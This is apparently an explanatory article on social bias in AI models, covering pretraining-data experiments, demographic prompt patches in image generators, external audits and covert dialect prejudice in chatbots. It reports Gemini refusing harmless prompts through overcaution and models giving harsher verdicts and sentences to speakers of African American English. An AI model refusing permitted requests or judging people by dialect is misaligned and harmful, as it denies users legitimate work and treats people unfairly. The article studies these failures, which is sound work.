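| Dolma 1.7 without Reddit | 56.3% | 60.4% |
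| Dolma 1.7 without Flan, a set of instruction examples | 55.3% | 61.4% |
| Falcon and Common Crawl text | 56.1% | 61.7% |
| The same, top 10% by the DCLM quality classifier | 59.8% | 63.7% |
| DCLM-Baseline, a filtered version of Common Crawl | 59.2% | 61.9% |
| The same, top 10% by the DCLM quality classifier | 57.3% | 62.9% |
| DCLM-Baseline, top 10% by an "educational value" classifier | 55.4% | 60.3% |
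| DCLM-Baseline, top 3% by the "educational value" classifier | 52.0% | 60.0% |

Removing Reddit made almost no difference to the overall scores, even though its user base makes it an obvious likely source of bias. Scores for gender moved closer to 50 per cent on both tests. Scores for race moved in opposite directions, so whether the change helped depends on which test one trusts. Mixing corpora had no consistent effect. Training on a blend of three quarters DCLM-Baseline and one quarter Dolma produced a higher StereoSet score (63.5 per cent) than training on either corpus alone.

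Filtering with the DCLM quality classifier raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points on the Falcon and Common Crawl text and lowered it by 1.85 on DCLM-Baseline. Yahia and colleagues take this as a sign that a filter's effect depends on the corpus. The reason may be simpler, since DCLM-Baseline's makers had already filtered it for quality and the second experiment filtered it again. The StereoSet score rose in both cases, by 2 points and 1 point respectively.

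The "educational value" filter is the clearest exception to the otherwise similar results. Keeping only the top 3 per cent of DCLM-Baseline cut the CrowS-Pairs score by more than seven points, and keeping the top 10 per cent cut it by nearly four. The StereoSet score fell by less than two points in each case. Perhaps educational pages contain fewer of the crude remarks that CrowS-Pairs is built from but still contain the milder associations in StereoSet. Discarding 97 per cent of a corpus also changes much else about it, including whose pages remain.

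### Ten random seeds

Each of these scores comes from a single training run. Magnusson and colleagues had trained three copies of every 1-billion-parameter model, each with a different random seed (the number that fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data), but Yahia and colleagues tested only one copy of each. We therefore need another set of models to estimate how much a score can vary by chance. For *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained Pythia at sizes up to 410 million parameters, using the same text each time and changing only the seed.

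The ten 410-million-parameter models score between 48.8 and 52.8 per cent on CrowS-Pairs. Seeds 3 and 4 have the two lowest scores, which nominally makes them the least biased. Van der Wal and colleagues had already identified both runs as faulty because their training loss suddenly spiked and their accuracy on ordinary tasks was out of line with the rest.

The other eight lie within about two points of each other, so the 1.85-point drop could easily be due to chance. The 3.70-point rise looks less likely to be chance, and the seven-point drop from the strict educational filter is very unlikely to be due to the seed. However, larger models trained on other data may vary by a different amount.

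Scores for single bias types are much less reliable. On physical appearance, the ten models range from 46 to 65 per cent, but that category has only 72 pairs, so the gap is 14 pairs. Van der Wal and colleagues, who studied gender bias, attribute the large variation they found to unreliable tests rather than real differences between the models. I would be equally cautious about the race scores, which moved in opposite directions after the removal of Reddit.

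### What post-training leaves in place

Yahia and colleagues used activation patching, which resembles finding a fault by swapping parts, to see whether post-training changes the inner workings behind these preferences. They tested OLMo 2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B before and after post-training, using sentences from StereoSet.

1. They ran a sentence pair normally and recorded the model's internal state at each word and layer, along with how strongly it preferred the stereotype.
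2. They ran the pair again with random noise added to the word for the group, which weakened the preference.
3. They repeated the noisy run but put back one of the recorded states, and measured how much of the lost preference returned.

For gender, OLMo's preference before post-training was 0.241, measured as a difference in average log-probability. Adding noise reduced it to 0.145, and restoring the state of the group word at the first layer recovered 70 per cent of the loss. After post-training, the same restoration recovered 69 per cent, and the pattern across the other layers and words was much the same.

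The researchers then put the state recorded before post-training into the post-trained model, and vice versa. At the group word in the first layer, the transplanted state worked as well as the model's own, to within 0.024 on a scale where 1 is full recovery. The strength of the preferences changed a little, but the change was clearly different from zero in only three of nine comparisons (three models and three bias types). All three were increases, the largest being 14 per cent for professions in OLMo.

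This is good evidence that ordinary post-training leaves the underlying mechanism alone, but it is not very surprising. Post-training barely changed the models' weights, so parts from the versions before and after it should be interchangeable. On a similarity measure where 1 means that two sets of weights point in the same direction, the two versions scored between 0.987 and 0.9999.

The noise also removed only 40 per cent of OLMo's gender preference. Some of the remainder may come from other clues in the sentence, or the noise may have been too weak to hide the word completely. Some may be unrelated to the group, because the stereotyped description is the more common wording in English.

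### Swapping the finetuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They studied 32 cognitive biases, such as the framing effect, in which a treatment with a "90% survival rate" seems better than one with a "10% mortality rate". Only a few of the 32, including stereotyping, are social.

The researchers finetuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three seeds per combination. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data, which suggests that pretraining influences these biases more. On a clustering score that runs from −1 to 1, grouping the models by pretraining gave 0.10, grouping them by instruction data gave 0.03, and random grouping gave 0.01. Even a score of 0.10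 indicates only loose clustering. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had finetuned showed the same pattern.

OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as pretraining text, so "pretraining" here covers more than data. To save computing power, the team also finetuned only a small set of added weights, which might leave more of the original model intact. The Llama and Mistral versions had gone through full finetuning, which reduces this concern.

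Finetuning still strongly affected the size of the biases. On one test of whether prior beliefs distort judgements of logic, both base models scored close to zero. After finetuning, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32. When the researchers swapped the instruction data, most of the T5 models' scores stayed positive and most of the OLMo models' scores stayed negative. Pretraining seems to have set the direction of the bias, but the bias hardly showed until finetuning. By contrast, the social stereotypes that Yahia and colleagues measured were already near full strength before post-training began.

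### Does debiasing have to happen in pretraining?

The main argument for intervening in pretraining is that post-training did not shift the scores. But these experiments used ordinary post-training, so they provide little evidence about tuning designed to remove stereotypes. Prejudice about dialect, which can also persist after post-training, is better evidence of what more deliberate tuning leaves behind.

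The early timing is also weaker evidence than it looks. A model trains on much the same mixture of text for most of pretraining, so its score should level off once it has learned the associations in that mixture, whether or not they have become hard to change. Testing for an early window would require changing the associations in the text partway through training and checking whether the model's associations change too.

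Changing the pretraining data across the 25 recipes usually moved the scores by only a few points, and not reliably downwards. This is compatible with the finding that debiasing belongs in pretraining, because none of the recipes was an attempt at debiasing. They changed which sites the text came from and how polished it was. Removing Reddit, or nine tenths of the pages, from a corpus can leave the ratio of "lazy" to "diligent" near "Italy" about the same.

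At least for models of this size, the results show that general data cleaning can't be relied on to remove stereotypes as a side effect. The strict educational filter shows that data can change a score substantially, but it did so on only one of the two tests. A proper trial would change only the stereotyped associations in the corpus and train each version with several seeds. Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models, so a research lab could run such a trial at 1 billion parameters.

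## Image generators: prompt rewriting and tuning, from DALL·E 2 to ChatGPT Images

Companies that sell image generators have often tried to correct bias after pretraining by changing the prompts or tuning the system that handles them. OpenAI's attempts are the best documented, because the company has described several of them and published before-and-after figures for one model.

### Adding words to the prompt

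In July 2022 OpenAI changed DALL·E 2 so that its pictures of people would better reflect the diversity of the world's population. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the technique was applied "at the system level" when a prompt described a person without giving a race or gender, as in "firefighter". OpenAI worked separately on the training data, where a safety filter had amplified some biases.

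In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI did not publish the underlying percentages, so the increase could have been from 1 to 12 per cent of users or from 8 to 96 per cent.

OpenAI also didn't explain the technique, so users tried to infer it from the pictures. *ChatGPT image bias*, a newsletter article (Popular AI, 2026), describes a thread from that month on OpenAI's developer forum about the company changing users' prompts. One user reported that a character's ethnicity changed from one image to the next. Adding hidden words such as "Asian" or "Black" to only some requests would have this effect, although image generators also vary characters by chance. The user planned to specify ethnicity and gender in every prompt, which should have kept the technique from applying.

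OpenAI documented its prompt rewriting for DALL·E 3. When a ChatGPT user requests an image, GPT-4 expands the request into a longer prompt, which DALL·E 3 uses to generate the image. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the people in early testers' images were mostly white, young and female. OpenAI therefore tuned ChatGPT's instructions so that the expanded prompts described more varied people. It aimed to rewrite only "ungrounded" prompts, meaning those that don't specify enough detail. For example, "A portrait of a veterinarian" would become several detailed scenes, each with a different vet.

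Early versions went too far, sometimes adding people to a scene or giving human characteristics to things that weren't human. Describing one person could also change how the model drew another. In a prompt about a violinist and a guitarist, calling the guitarist Asian made DALL·E 3 draw the violinist as Asian too, but calling the guitarist African had no such effect.

OpenAI tested how well several versions of prompt rewriting produced the behaviour it wanted. The untuned instructions scored 60.8 and the tuned ones 64.0. Adding a second rewriting step, by a specially trained GPT-3.5, raised the score to 77.1. OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0 because an extra step would have made the system slower and more complex. The scores are meaningful only relative to each other, but the launched version achieved only about a fifth of the improvement OpenAI had shown was possible.

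According to Popular AI, the researcher Derek Leben extracted a set of instructions in December 2023 that told the model to specify each person's gender and ancestry, and to choose among ancestries with "EQUAL probability". That rule had disappeared by January 2024. In the same month, a developer complained that a request for a child named Kate making pizza with friends had come back with the children labelled Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern, and asked whether ethnicity could be left unspecified.

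### Gemini in February 2024

Google launched a feature for generating images of people in its Gemini app in early February 2024 and paused it about three weeks later. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained why in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning didn't allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those about particular historical settings. The model also became far more cautious than Google had intended, and refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive. Raghavan called the resulting images "embarrassing and wrong".

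Google did not publish the tuning, but a simple rule shows how such errors can arise. Suppose software adds a random ancestry to each person whenever a prompt contains no word for race. "Four people walking dogs" and "four samurai in 1600" both qualify. The rule ignores the words "samurai" and "1600", which tell a reader not to expect a range of ancestries. If it chooses equally among five ancestries, the chance that all four samurai come out East Asian is 1 in 625. An exception for samurai would fix that prompt but not prompts for Vikings, popes or the Ming court. Tuning on examples can fail in the same way if the examples are all football players and dog walkers.

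Unnecessary refusals can come from a similar shortcut applied to words that are in the prompt. A filter that treats "white" or "Black" as a warning sign will block some abusive requests, but also "a white veterinarian with a dog", one of Google's examples of a prompt that Gemini should follow exactly. Making either rule less sensitive reduces one kind of mistake and increases another. To reduce both, the system has to consider more of the prompt.

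Critics object to demographic patches for different reasons. Popular AI argues that they override users' requests, so users have to spend time correcting who appears in the image. It cites a 2025 complaint from a user of Adobe's Firefly, who got unwanted mixtures of people in historical illustrations despite explicit instructions. Individual complaints like this don't show how common the problem is. Wang and colleagues trace errors like Gemini's to fairness research that ignores real differences between groups, while Smith and colleagues find the patches too superficial. All three objections can apply to the same product, which might diversify a medieval court and still draw nearly every engineer as a man.

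### OpenAI's figures for GPT-4o

In March 2025 OpenAI introduced an image generator built into GPT-4o, its main chat model at the time. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares it with DALL·E 3 on underspecified prompts such as "a doctor" or "a happy person". The table gives results for images of individuals, except in the last row, which comes from a separate test.

| Measure | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
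|---|---|---|
| Male | 86% | 79% |
| White | 90% | 67% |
| Black | 0% | 19% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Prompts with mixed gender in 20 images | 35% | 46% |
| Gender entropy | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Prompts with mixed race in 20 images | 52% | 85% |
| Race entropy | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Expected attributes on historical and similar prompts | 92% | 97% |

Most of the large fall in the white share corresponds to a rise in the Black share, from 0 to 19 per cent. The East Asian share fell from 7 to 2 per cent. Indian people made up another 2 per cent, and there were no Southeast Asian people. In 2022 OpenAI wanted its images to reflect the world's population, more than half of which lives in Asia. By 2025 it said that its choices might not match any particular culture or region, and that no single balance was correct.

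The mixed-output measure is the share of prompts for which 20 attempts produce more than one gender, or more than one race. It is a low bar, since 19 male doctors and one female doctor count as mixed. Entropy measures how evenly the results are spread. For two genders, with p as the share of men, it is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This equals 1 for an even split, 0.29 for 19 men and one woman, and 0 if everyone is the same gender. With more than two groups, dividing by the logarithm of the number of groups keeps the scale between 0 and 1.

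An overall split of 79 to 21 has an entropy of 0.74, but OpenAI reports only 0.27 for GPT-4o, probably because it calculated entropy for each prompt and then took an average. If 79 prompts always produced men and 21 always produced women, the overall split would be 79 to 21 but the average entropy would be zero. If every prompt had a 79:21 split, only about 1 per cent of prompts would give 20 people of the same gender, but in OpenAI's test 54 per cent did. The occupation or description in the prompt therefore still largely determined the person's gender. This could remain true even if a developer reduced the overall share of men to 50 per cent, because the developer could do so by making more prompts always produce women.

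The last row of the table covers a test relevant to Gemini's problem. OpenAI used prompts such as "the founding fathers", for which it expected no variety, and counted how often the images had the expected attributes. Mismatches fell from 8 to 3 per cent while variety on open-ended prompts increased, so a developer can improve both at once. It is unclear whether a patch achieved this, because GPT-4o's generator also has a different design from DALL·E 3 and follows instructions better, and OpenAI did not separate the effect of these differences from that of any patch. It listed more diverse post-training examples as future work.

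OpenAI called entropy and mixed outputs "key metrics" for measuring its progress on gender. Neither metric appears in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) or *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026). Both cards report how well OpenAI blocks images that violate its policies, and give no figures for gender, race or skin tone. The later card has a category for hate, but a model that produced a hundred men from a hundred requests for an engineer would not violate a hate policy.

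### Audits of newer generators

Outside researchers have filled part of the gap, though none of the audits below covers ChatGPT Images 2.5. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image with four prompts that ought to be interchangeable: "a person", "a human being", "an individual" and "someone". Each model produced 400 images per prompt, and a program labelled the faces.

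Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026), in *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, took 25 prompts from university course materials and generated ten images for each with GPT Image 2 and Google's Imagen 4. Two people labelled the results. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), an image dataset, includes Midjourney images of 67 occupations, each requested once by name and once by a description of the role. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 images of 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion.

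| Generator | People requested | Men | White or light-skinned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 | A person, with no other details | 71% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | A person, with no other details | 6% | 96% |
| GPT Image 2 | One person in software engineering | 93% | 84% |
| Imagen 4 | One person in software engineering | 76% | 95% |
| Midjourney | 67 occupations | 74% | not reported |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 20 occupations | 70% | 62% |

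The prompts and labelling methods differ between rows, so the rows can't be ranked. They do show that strong skews persist in commercial products and don't always favour men. Averaging the two models in Balestrio's audit gives 61.5 per cent women, a mild imbalance that neither model shows. Small changes in a prompt's wording also affect the gender balance. GPT Image 1.5 drew men 99 per cent of the time for "a human being" and 27.5 per cent for "someone". Midjourney drew men in 82 per cent of images when the prompt named the occupation and 66 per cent when it described the role.

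GPT Image 1.5's 97 per cent white share may not be a step back from the 67 per cent that OpenAI reported for GPT-4o. Balestrio used only very general prompts and sent them through a developer interface that may not apply the same corrections as ChatGPT.

In the software-engineering audit, GPT Image 2 drew 125 men and 9 women in pictures of one person. All nine women came from prompts about designing user interfaces. For comparison, about 74 per cent of computer science bachelor's students in the US are men. The 134 pictures come from few prompts, so the exact share could easily change with different course materials. On the prompts about using AI, for instance, GPT Image 2 drew ten men and Imagen 4 drew ten women.

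GPT Image 2's pictures of groups were much more balanced than its individual portraits. Men made up 52 per cent of the people in them, and the groups usually included several skin tones. OpenAI had found a similar difference with GPT-4o, where men made up 79 per cent of people drawn individually and 56 per cent of those drawn in groups. One likely reason is that a model draws everyone in a group together and can vary them, whereas each portrait is a separate request with no record of the previous ones. A teacher who adds one portrait to each lecture could therefore end up with portraits of mostly light-skinned men across the course.

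Newer versions are not reliably less skewed. In images from the four Stable Diffusion models in Gupta and Brown's study, men made up 77, 77, 81 and 70 per cent of the people shown, from the oldest model to the newest, while the share of white people rose from 57 to 62 per cent. The most biased of the four, SDXL, is also one of the most widely used. Women made up 31 per cent of the hair stylists in its images, against 92 per cent of those in the US workforce.

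*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) compares generated people with US population data, using place names, occupations and surnames as clues to race. Google's commercial model Imagen 4 Fast over-represented white people more than either of two open models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell, and its skin tones were lighter and more uniform.

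Counting people can also miss differences in how a model depicts them. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 generators, including GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana Pro, with prompts that stated the person's race or nationality and never mentioned looks. Programs trained on human ratings of attractiveness then scored the faces. On both main measures, every generator's white faces scored higher on average than its Black and Nigerian ones.

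These programs could be biased towards white faces, so the researchers also ran them on photographs of real people. On one measure, the gap between white and Black faces was 0.23 standard deviations in the photographs and 0.61 in the generated images. Bias in the scoring program alone would not explain this increase. A patch that inserted "Black" into a fixed share of prompts would raise the number of Black people shown but could leave this gap unchanged.

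### System prompts in eight open models

OpenAI instructs a language model to rewrite prompts. Many newer open generators also use a language model to process the user's request, and give it fixed instructions called a system prompt. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical*, tested whether this adds bias. They generated ten images for each of 1,024 prompts with eight open models, four of which use a language model in this way. Their bias score runs from 0, for an even spread of groups, to 1.

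The models that use a language model scored higher on average, but they also differ from the others in training data and design, so the language model may not be the cause. The ranking depends partly on which program labels the images. When GPT-4o labeled them, FLUX.1 Kontext, which doesn't use a language model, scored 0.886, and SANA 1.5, which does, scored 0.859.

A more direct test changed only the system prompt. The table shows bias scores for prompts that name just an occupation, such as "a botanist".

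| System prompt | Qwen-Image | SANA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| None | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| Fixed fairness instruction | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| Instruction written for each request | 0.804 | 0.746 |

Removing the system prompt lowered the scores by only about 0.01, so the default instructions account for very little of the skew. A fixed instruction to be fair made both models slightly worse. Park and colleagues' FairPro method worked best. It has the language model look for stereotypes that a request might trigger and then write a new system prompt for that request, with instructions to keep any trait the user specified and vary only the others. Rewriting the user's prompt in a similar way had little effect, lowering Qwen-Image's score by 0.009 and raising SANA's by 0.005.

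An instruction tailored to the request did better than a fixed one, which fits the explanation of Gemini's failure. But even the best scores, 0.804 and 0.746, are much closer to 1 than to 0. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not remove bias from the underlying model.

### Speed, control and what a patch has to know

Patches leave a large bias in place, but they are quick to apply. OpenAI changed DALL·E 2 within about three months of opening its preview, in response to problems that early users had reported. FairPro requires no training and makes image generation about 5 per cent slower on Qwen-Image and 23 per cent slower on SANA, where it reduced the gender score from 0.906 to 0.771 across the full set of prompts. A company can also withdraw a bad patch quickly, as OpenAI seems to have done with its rule on equal probabilities.

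A patch can also adapt to the user, which is hard to do by changing the training data. A developer who balances a dataset has to choose targets before anyone makes a request, but a teacher in Lagos and a teacher in Seoul may reasonably expect different people in a picture of "a classroom". OpenAI says it eventually wants underspecified prompts to produce images suited to the user's location, which requires some adjustment at the time of the request, however good the training data is.

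Rewriting gives users less control if they can't see it. OpenAI's developer interface now returns the revised prompt with the image, so developers can at least check what changed. Popular AI also cites an experiment in which 1,891 people tried to reproduce a target picture. Automatic rewriting cut DALL·E 3's advantage over DALL·E 2 by 58 per cent. The experiment tested rewriting in general on a task that demands precision, so it is weak evidence about the effect of demographic additions.

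Specifying what you want, the usual advice to dissatisfied users, doesn't always work. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turned stereotypes from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs into 1,831 scenes, each with a neutral prompt, one that asks for the stereotype and one that asks for its opposite. The study focused on the open model Qwen-Image. In scenes where all three of the model's neutral images showed the stereotype, requests for the stereotype succeeded 97 per cent of the time and requests for the opposite 54 per cent. Asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation", the model drew a man in every image sampled. Adding demographic words to a prompt, as the early patches are thought to have done, would be least reliable in scenes like these.

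The commercial models also produced stereotyped images from the neutral prompts. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT Image 2 averaged 3.49 and Google's Nano Banana 2 averaged 3.16. These scores don't represent ordinary use, because Dai and colleagues kept only the scenes for which Qwen-Image had produced stereotypes, about 39 per cent of the original set. Nano Banana 2 also returned no image for 21 per cent of requests, mostly those involving race, religion or profession, so its average leaves out many of the sensitive cases. If the missing images were refusals, Google may still be dealing with the over-caution it described in 2024.

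Dai and colleagues then tried to reduce the stereotypes in Qwen-Image by rewriting prompts and adjusting the model's numerical representations of them. When they told the system which stereotype a prompt was likely to trigger, the best method improved a combined score for bias and accuracy by up to 9.5 points. When software had to find the relevant stereotype in a database, the gain was at most 2.9 points, even though the database was built from the same stereotypes as the test.

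## Dialect and children's stories: what tuning changes in text models

Chatbot companies also try to correct bias after pretraining, mainly by tuning a model towards answers people prefer. A tuned chatbot will rarely insult a group when a user asks about that group directly. It may still show bias when nobody names the group, because ordinary post-training largely preserves the stereotypes the model learned earlier. Researchers had already found this problem in word embeddings, a simpler technology.

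### Debiased word embeddings

A word embedding turns each word into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that words from similar contexts get similar vectors. In embeddings learned from news or web text, "nurse" sits closer to "she" than to "he". In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed measuring a word's gender bias as

bias(w) = w · (he − she)

This is the word's position along a line from "she" to "he". Their method sets that position to zero for every word except those that are gendered by definition, such as "mother". The table shows the effect on invented vectors of three numbers, where the first number represents gender.

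| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−0.6, 0.8, 0.0) | (0, 0.8, 0.0) |
| receptionist | (−0.6, 0.7, 0.2) | (0, 0.7, 0.2) |
| captain | (0.6, 0.1, 0.8) | (0, 0.1, 0.8) |

The formula no longer shows any bias, but "nurse" is still next to "receptionist" and far from "captain" because the other two numbers also reflect who tends to do these jobs.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that this happens in real embeddings. They took the 500 words with the strongest male bias and the 500 with the strongest female bias, and had software sort the debiased vectors into two clusters without information about gender. The clusters matched the words' original bias 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent before debiasing. A second method, which changed how the embedding was trained, still left a match of 85.6 per cent because it relied on the same definition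 of bias.

Some of this clustering reflects the words' ordinary meanings. The words most strongly associated with men included "rookie" and "training camp", and those most strongly associated with women included "bra" and "breastfeeding", which would probably form separate clusters by subject alone. Still, Gonen and Goldberg worried that a program that screens résumés could learn to favour men from male-associated words, even if the text never includes "he" or "she".

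### Matched guise probing

Chatbots can show the same split between what a developer has corrected and what remains. The best-known evidence comes from Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They adapted a technique from linguistics in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. The dialects here were African American English (AAE), which linguists associate with the descendants of enslaved African Americans, and Standardized American English (SAE). Their version, matched guise probing, works as follows:

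1. Take a tweet in AAE and its translation into SAE. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up".
2. Put each version into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be".
3. Record the probability that the model gives to each of a list of next words, such as "lazy" or "intelligent".
4. For each word, average log (probability after AAE ÷ probability after SAE) over all the pairs.

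If "lazy" has a probability of 0.004 after the AAE version and 0.002 after the SAE version, the score for that pair is ln 2, or about 0.69. A positive average means the model associates the word more with AAE, even though the prompt does not mention race.

The team used 2,019 translated pairs, plus a set of unpaired tweets in each dialect, and tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies begun in 1933 in which Americans chose words to describe ethnic groups. The team also asked the models directly about African Americans. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, lists the top five adjectives for each model.

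| Model | Tuned on human feedback | Asked about African Americans | Given a text in AAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | No | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | Yes | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

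On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the average rating of the openly stated adjectives rose from −0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. The average for the dialect adjectives went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change small enough to be due to chance. Hofmann and colleagues write that human feedback "exacerbates" the gap between stated and hidden stereotypes, but the gap widened because the stated stereotypes became more positive. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of human feedback, because OpenAI may have changed other parts of the training between the two models.

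Larger models processed AAE better and had more positive stated views of African Americans, but their dialect prejudice was stronger.

The researchers then had the models match the speakers with jobs. The jobs least associated with AAE mostly need a degree, such as psychologist, professor and economist, while those most associated with it included cook, soldier and guard. In invented trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7 per cent of AAE speakers and 62.1 per cent of SAE speakers. When told the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life in prison for 27.7 per cent of AAE speakers and 22.8 per cent of SAE speakers. T5 base, one of the four versions of T5, was an exception to the sentencing result.

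Hofmann and colleagues also tested other dialects, including Appalachian English, and text containing random errors, and found that a general bias against non-standard writing could not account for the results. Individual features of AAE, such as "finna" for "about to", were enough to trigger the stereotypes.

### Why human feedback misses dialect

Hofmann and colleagues' explanation is that the common datasets for human-feedback training contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. People who build and test models know to look for open racism, so they remove that. Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, one of Hofmann's co-authors, calls this "playing whack-a-mole" in Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI*.

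Preference training may even discourage use of the dialect. It typically relies on a reward model, a program that scores possible answers in place of a human judge. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports that reward models generally score answers in mainstream English higher than answers in African American English, even when the user wrote in that dialect. A chatbot tuned on those scores would learn to steer the conversation toward mainstream English.

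Adding African American English (AAE) to the tuning data has helped little so far. In *Aligning to What?* (2025), post-training hardly changed the hidden dialect associations in versions of Llama 3 and Mistral, and using preference data translated into AAE changed them only slightly. The translated data covered general helpfulness and harmlessness, so it added more AAE to the training without directly teaching fair judgments of AAE speakers.

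### Dialect tests on newer models

In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) repeated parts of the experiment on three newer models, using 15 pairs of sentences. They asked the models to pick adjectives from a short list and to choose between two jobs. Another language model then scored the answers for bias from 1 to 10. The lower rows of the table show the AAE score minus the SAE score.

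| Result | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.2 | Phi-4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Intelligent", SAE then AAE | 14, 7 | 14, 6 | 15, 14 |
| "Lazy", SAE then AAE | 3, 10 | 10, 14 | 3, 8 |
| Janitor, not software engineer, SAE then AAE | 8, 14 | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Bias gap with a plain prompt | 2.03 | 1.19 | 0.25 |
| Bias gap with an instruction to be unbiased | 0.67 | 1.47 | 0.29 |
| Bias gap after step-by-step reasoning | 0.68 | 1.95 | 0.30 |
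| Bias gap after critique and revision | 0.38 | 0.51 | −0.04 |

The commercial model started with the largest gap. Telling a model to be unbiased helped Claude but made Llama slightly worse, so developers can't assume that a prompt that works on one model will work on another. Having the model criticise and revise its first answer narrowed the gap in all three. Reassuringly, when asked whether the writer was likely to get into trouble, the models nearly always answered "unlikely" for both dialects.

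With 15 pairs, a few sentences can change a result, and some pairs differ in more than dialect. In one, "exhausted" became "tired as hell", which adds a mild swear word.

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on the same 2,019 pairs of tweets that Hofmann's team used. They had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. They measured the gap between dialects by dividing the average difference in rating by the standard deviation of the differences. For example, an average difference of 0.3 points with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives 0.6, a medium effect.

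When the models rated one tweet at a time, they favoured SAE on nearly all traits, but most effects were small to medium. The largest effects were for the traits "articulate" (0.59 to 0.69), "incoherent" and "unsophisticated". These traits concern how a text is written, so the models may partly be responding to informal spelling rather than judging character. When the models saw both tweets together, the gaps mostly grew, by 52 per cent on average for DeepSeek-V3.

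Naming the dialects in the side-by-side test widened the gap further for DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT-4 model. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contradicting the earlier finding that models are less prejudiced when race is explicit. But Hofmann's team asked models what African Americans are like, a question developers have had strong reason to prepare for. A request to rate a tweet labelled as African-American Vernacular English is much less obviously a test of racism.

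The same team tried to reduce the gap directly by tuning Llama to give each AAE tweet the score it had given the SAE version. When the model rated tweets singly, as in the tuning, the gap shrank for about half the traits and grew for others. When it compared two tweets, the gap grew for eight of the twelve traits.

These follow-ups support the original finding about traits, though the effect ranges from large in Claude Haiku 4.5 to slight in Phi-4 Mini. Neither follow-up repeated the trials or tested the leading models of late 2026, so the conviction and death-sentence figures are evidence only about the models originally tested.

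### Animal characters in 23,800 stories

Tuning might also change what a model leaves out. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) of the University of Washington studied this with stories about talking animals. They gave six models openings such as "and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river.' Upon arriving", and asked for up to three sentences. They varied the animal (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit), the place (farm, kitchen, river or store) and the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. They generated 50 stories for each combination, 23,800 in total.

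Software then found the pronouns that referred to the animal. Its labels closely matched the researchers' own on a sample of 200 stories. "Neutral" includes stories that use "it" and stories that only repeat the animal's name. The models almost never used "they" for a single animal.

The team compared its results with those from 1,327 people who had completed nearly the same opening for *The Pudding*, a data-journalism site. The last column of the table, calculated from the other figures, shows what share of the animals with a gender were female.

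| Writer | Neutral | Male | Female | Female share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| All models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 5% |
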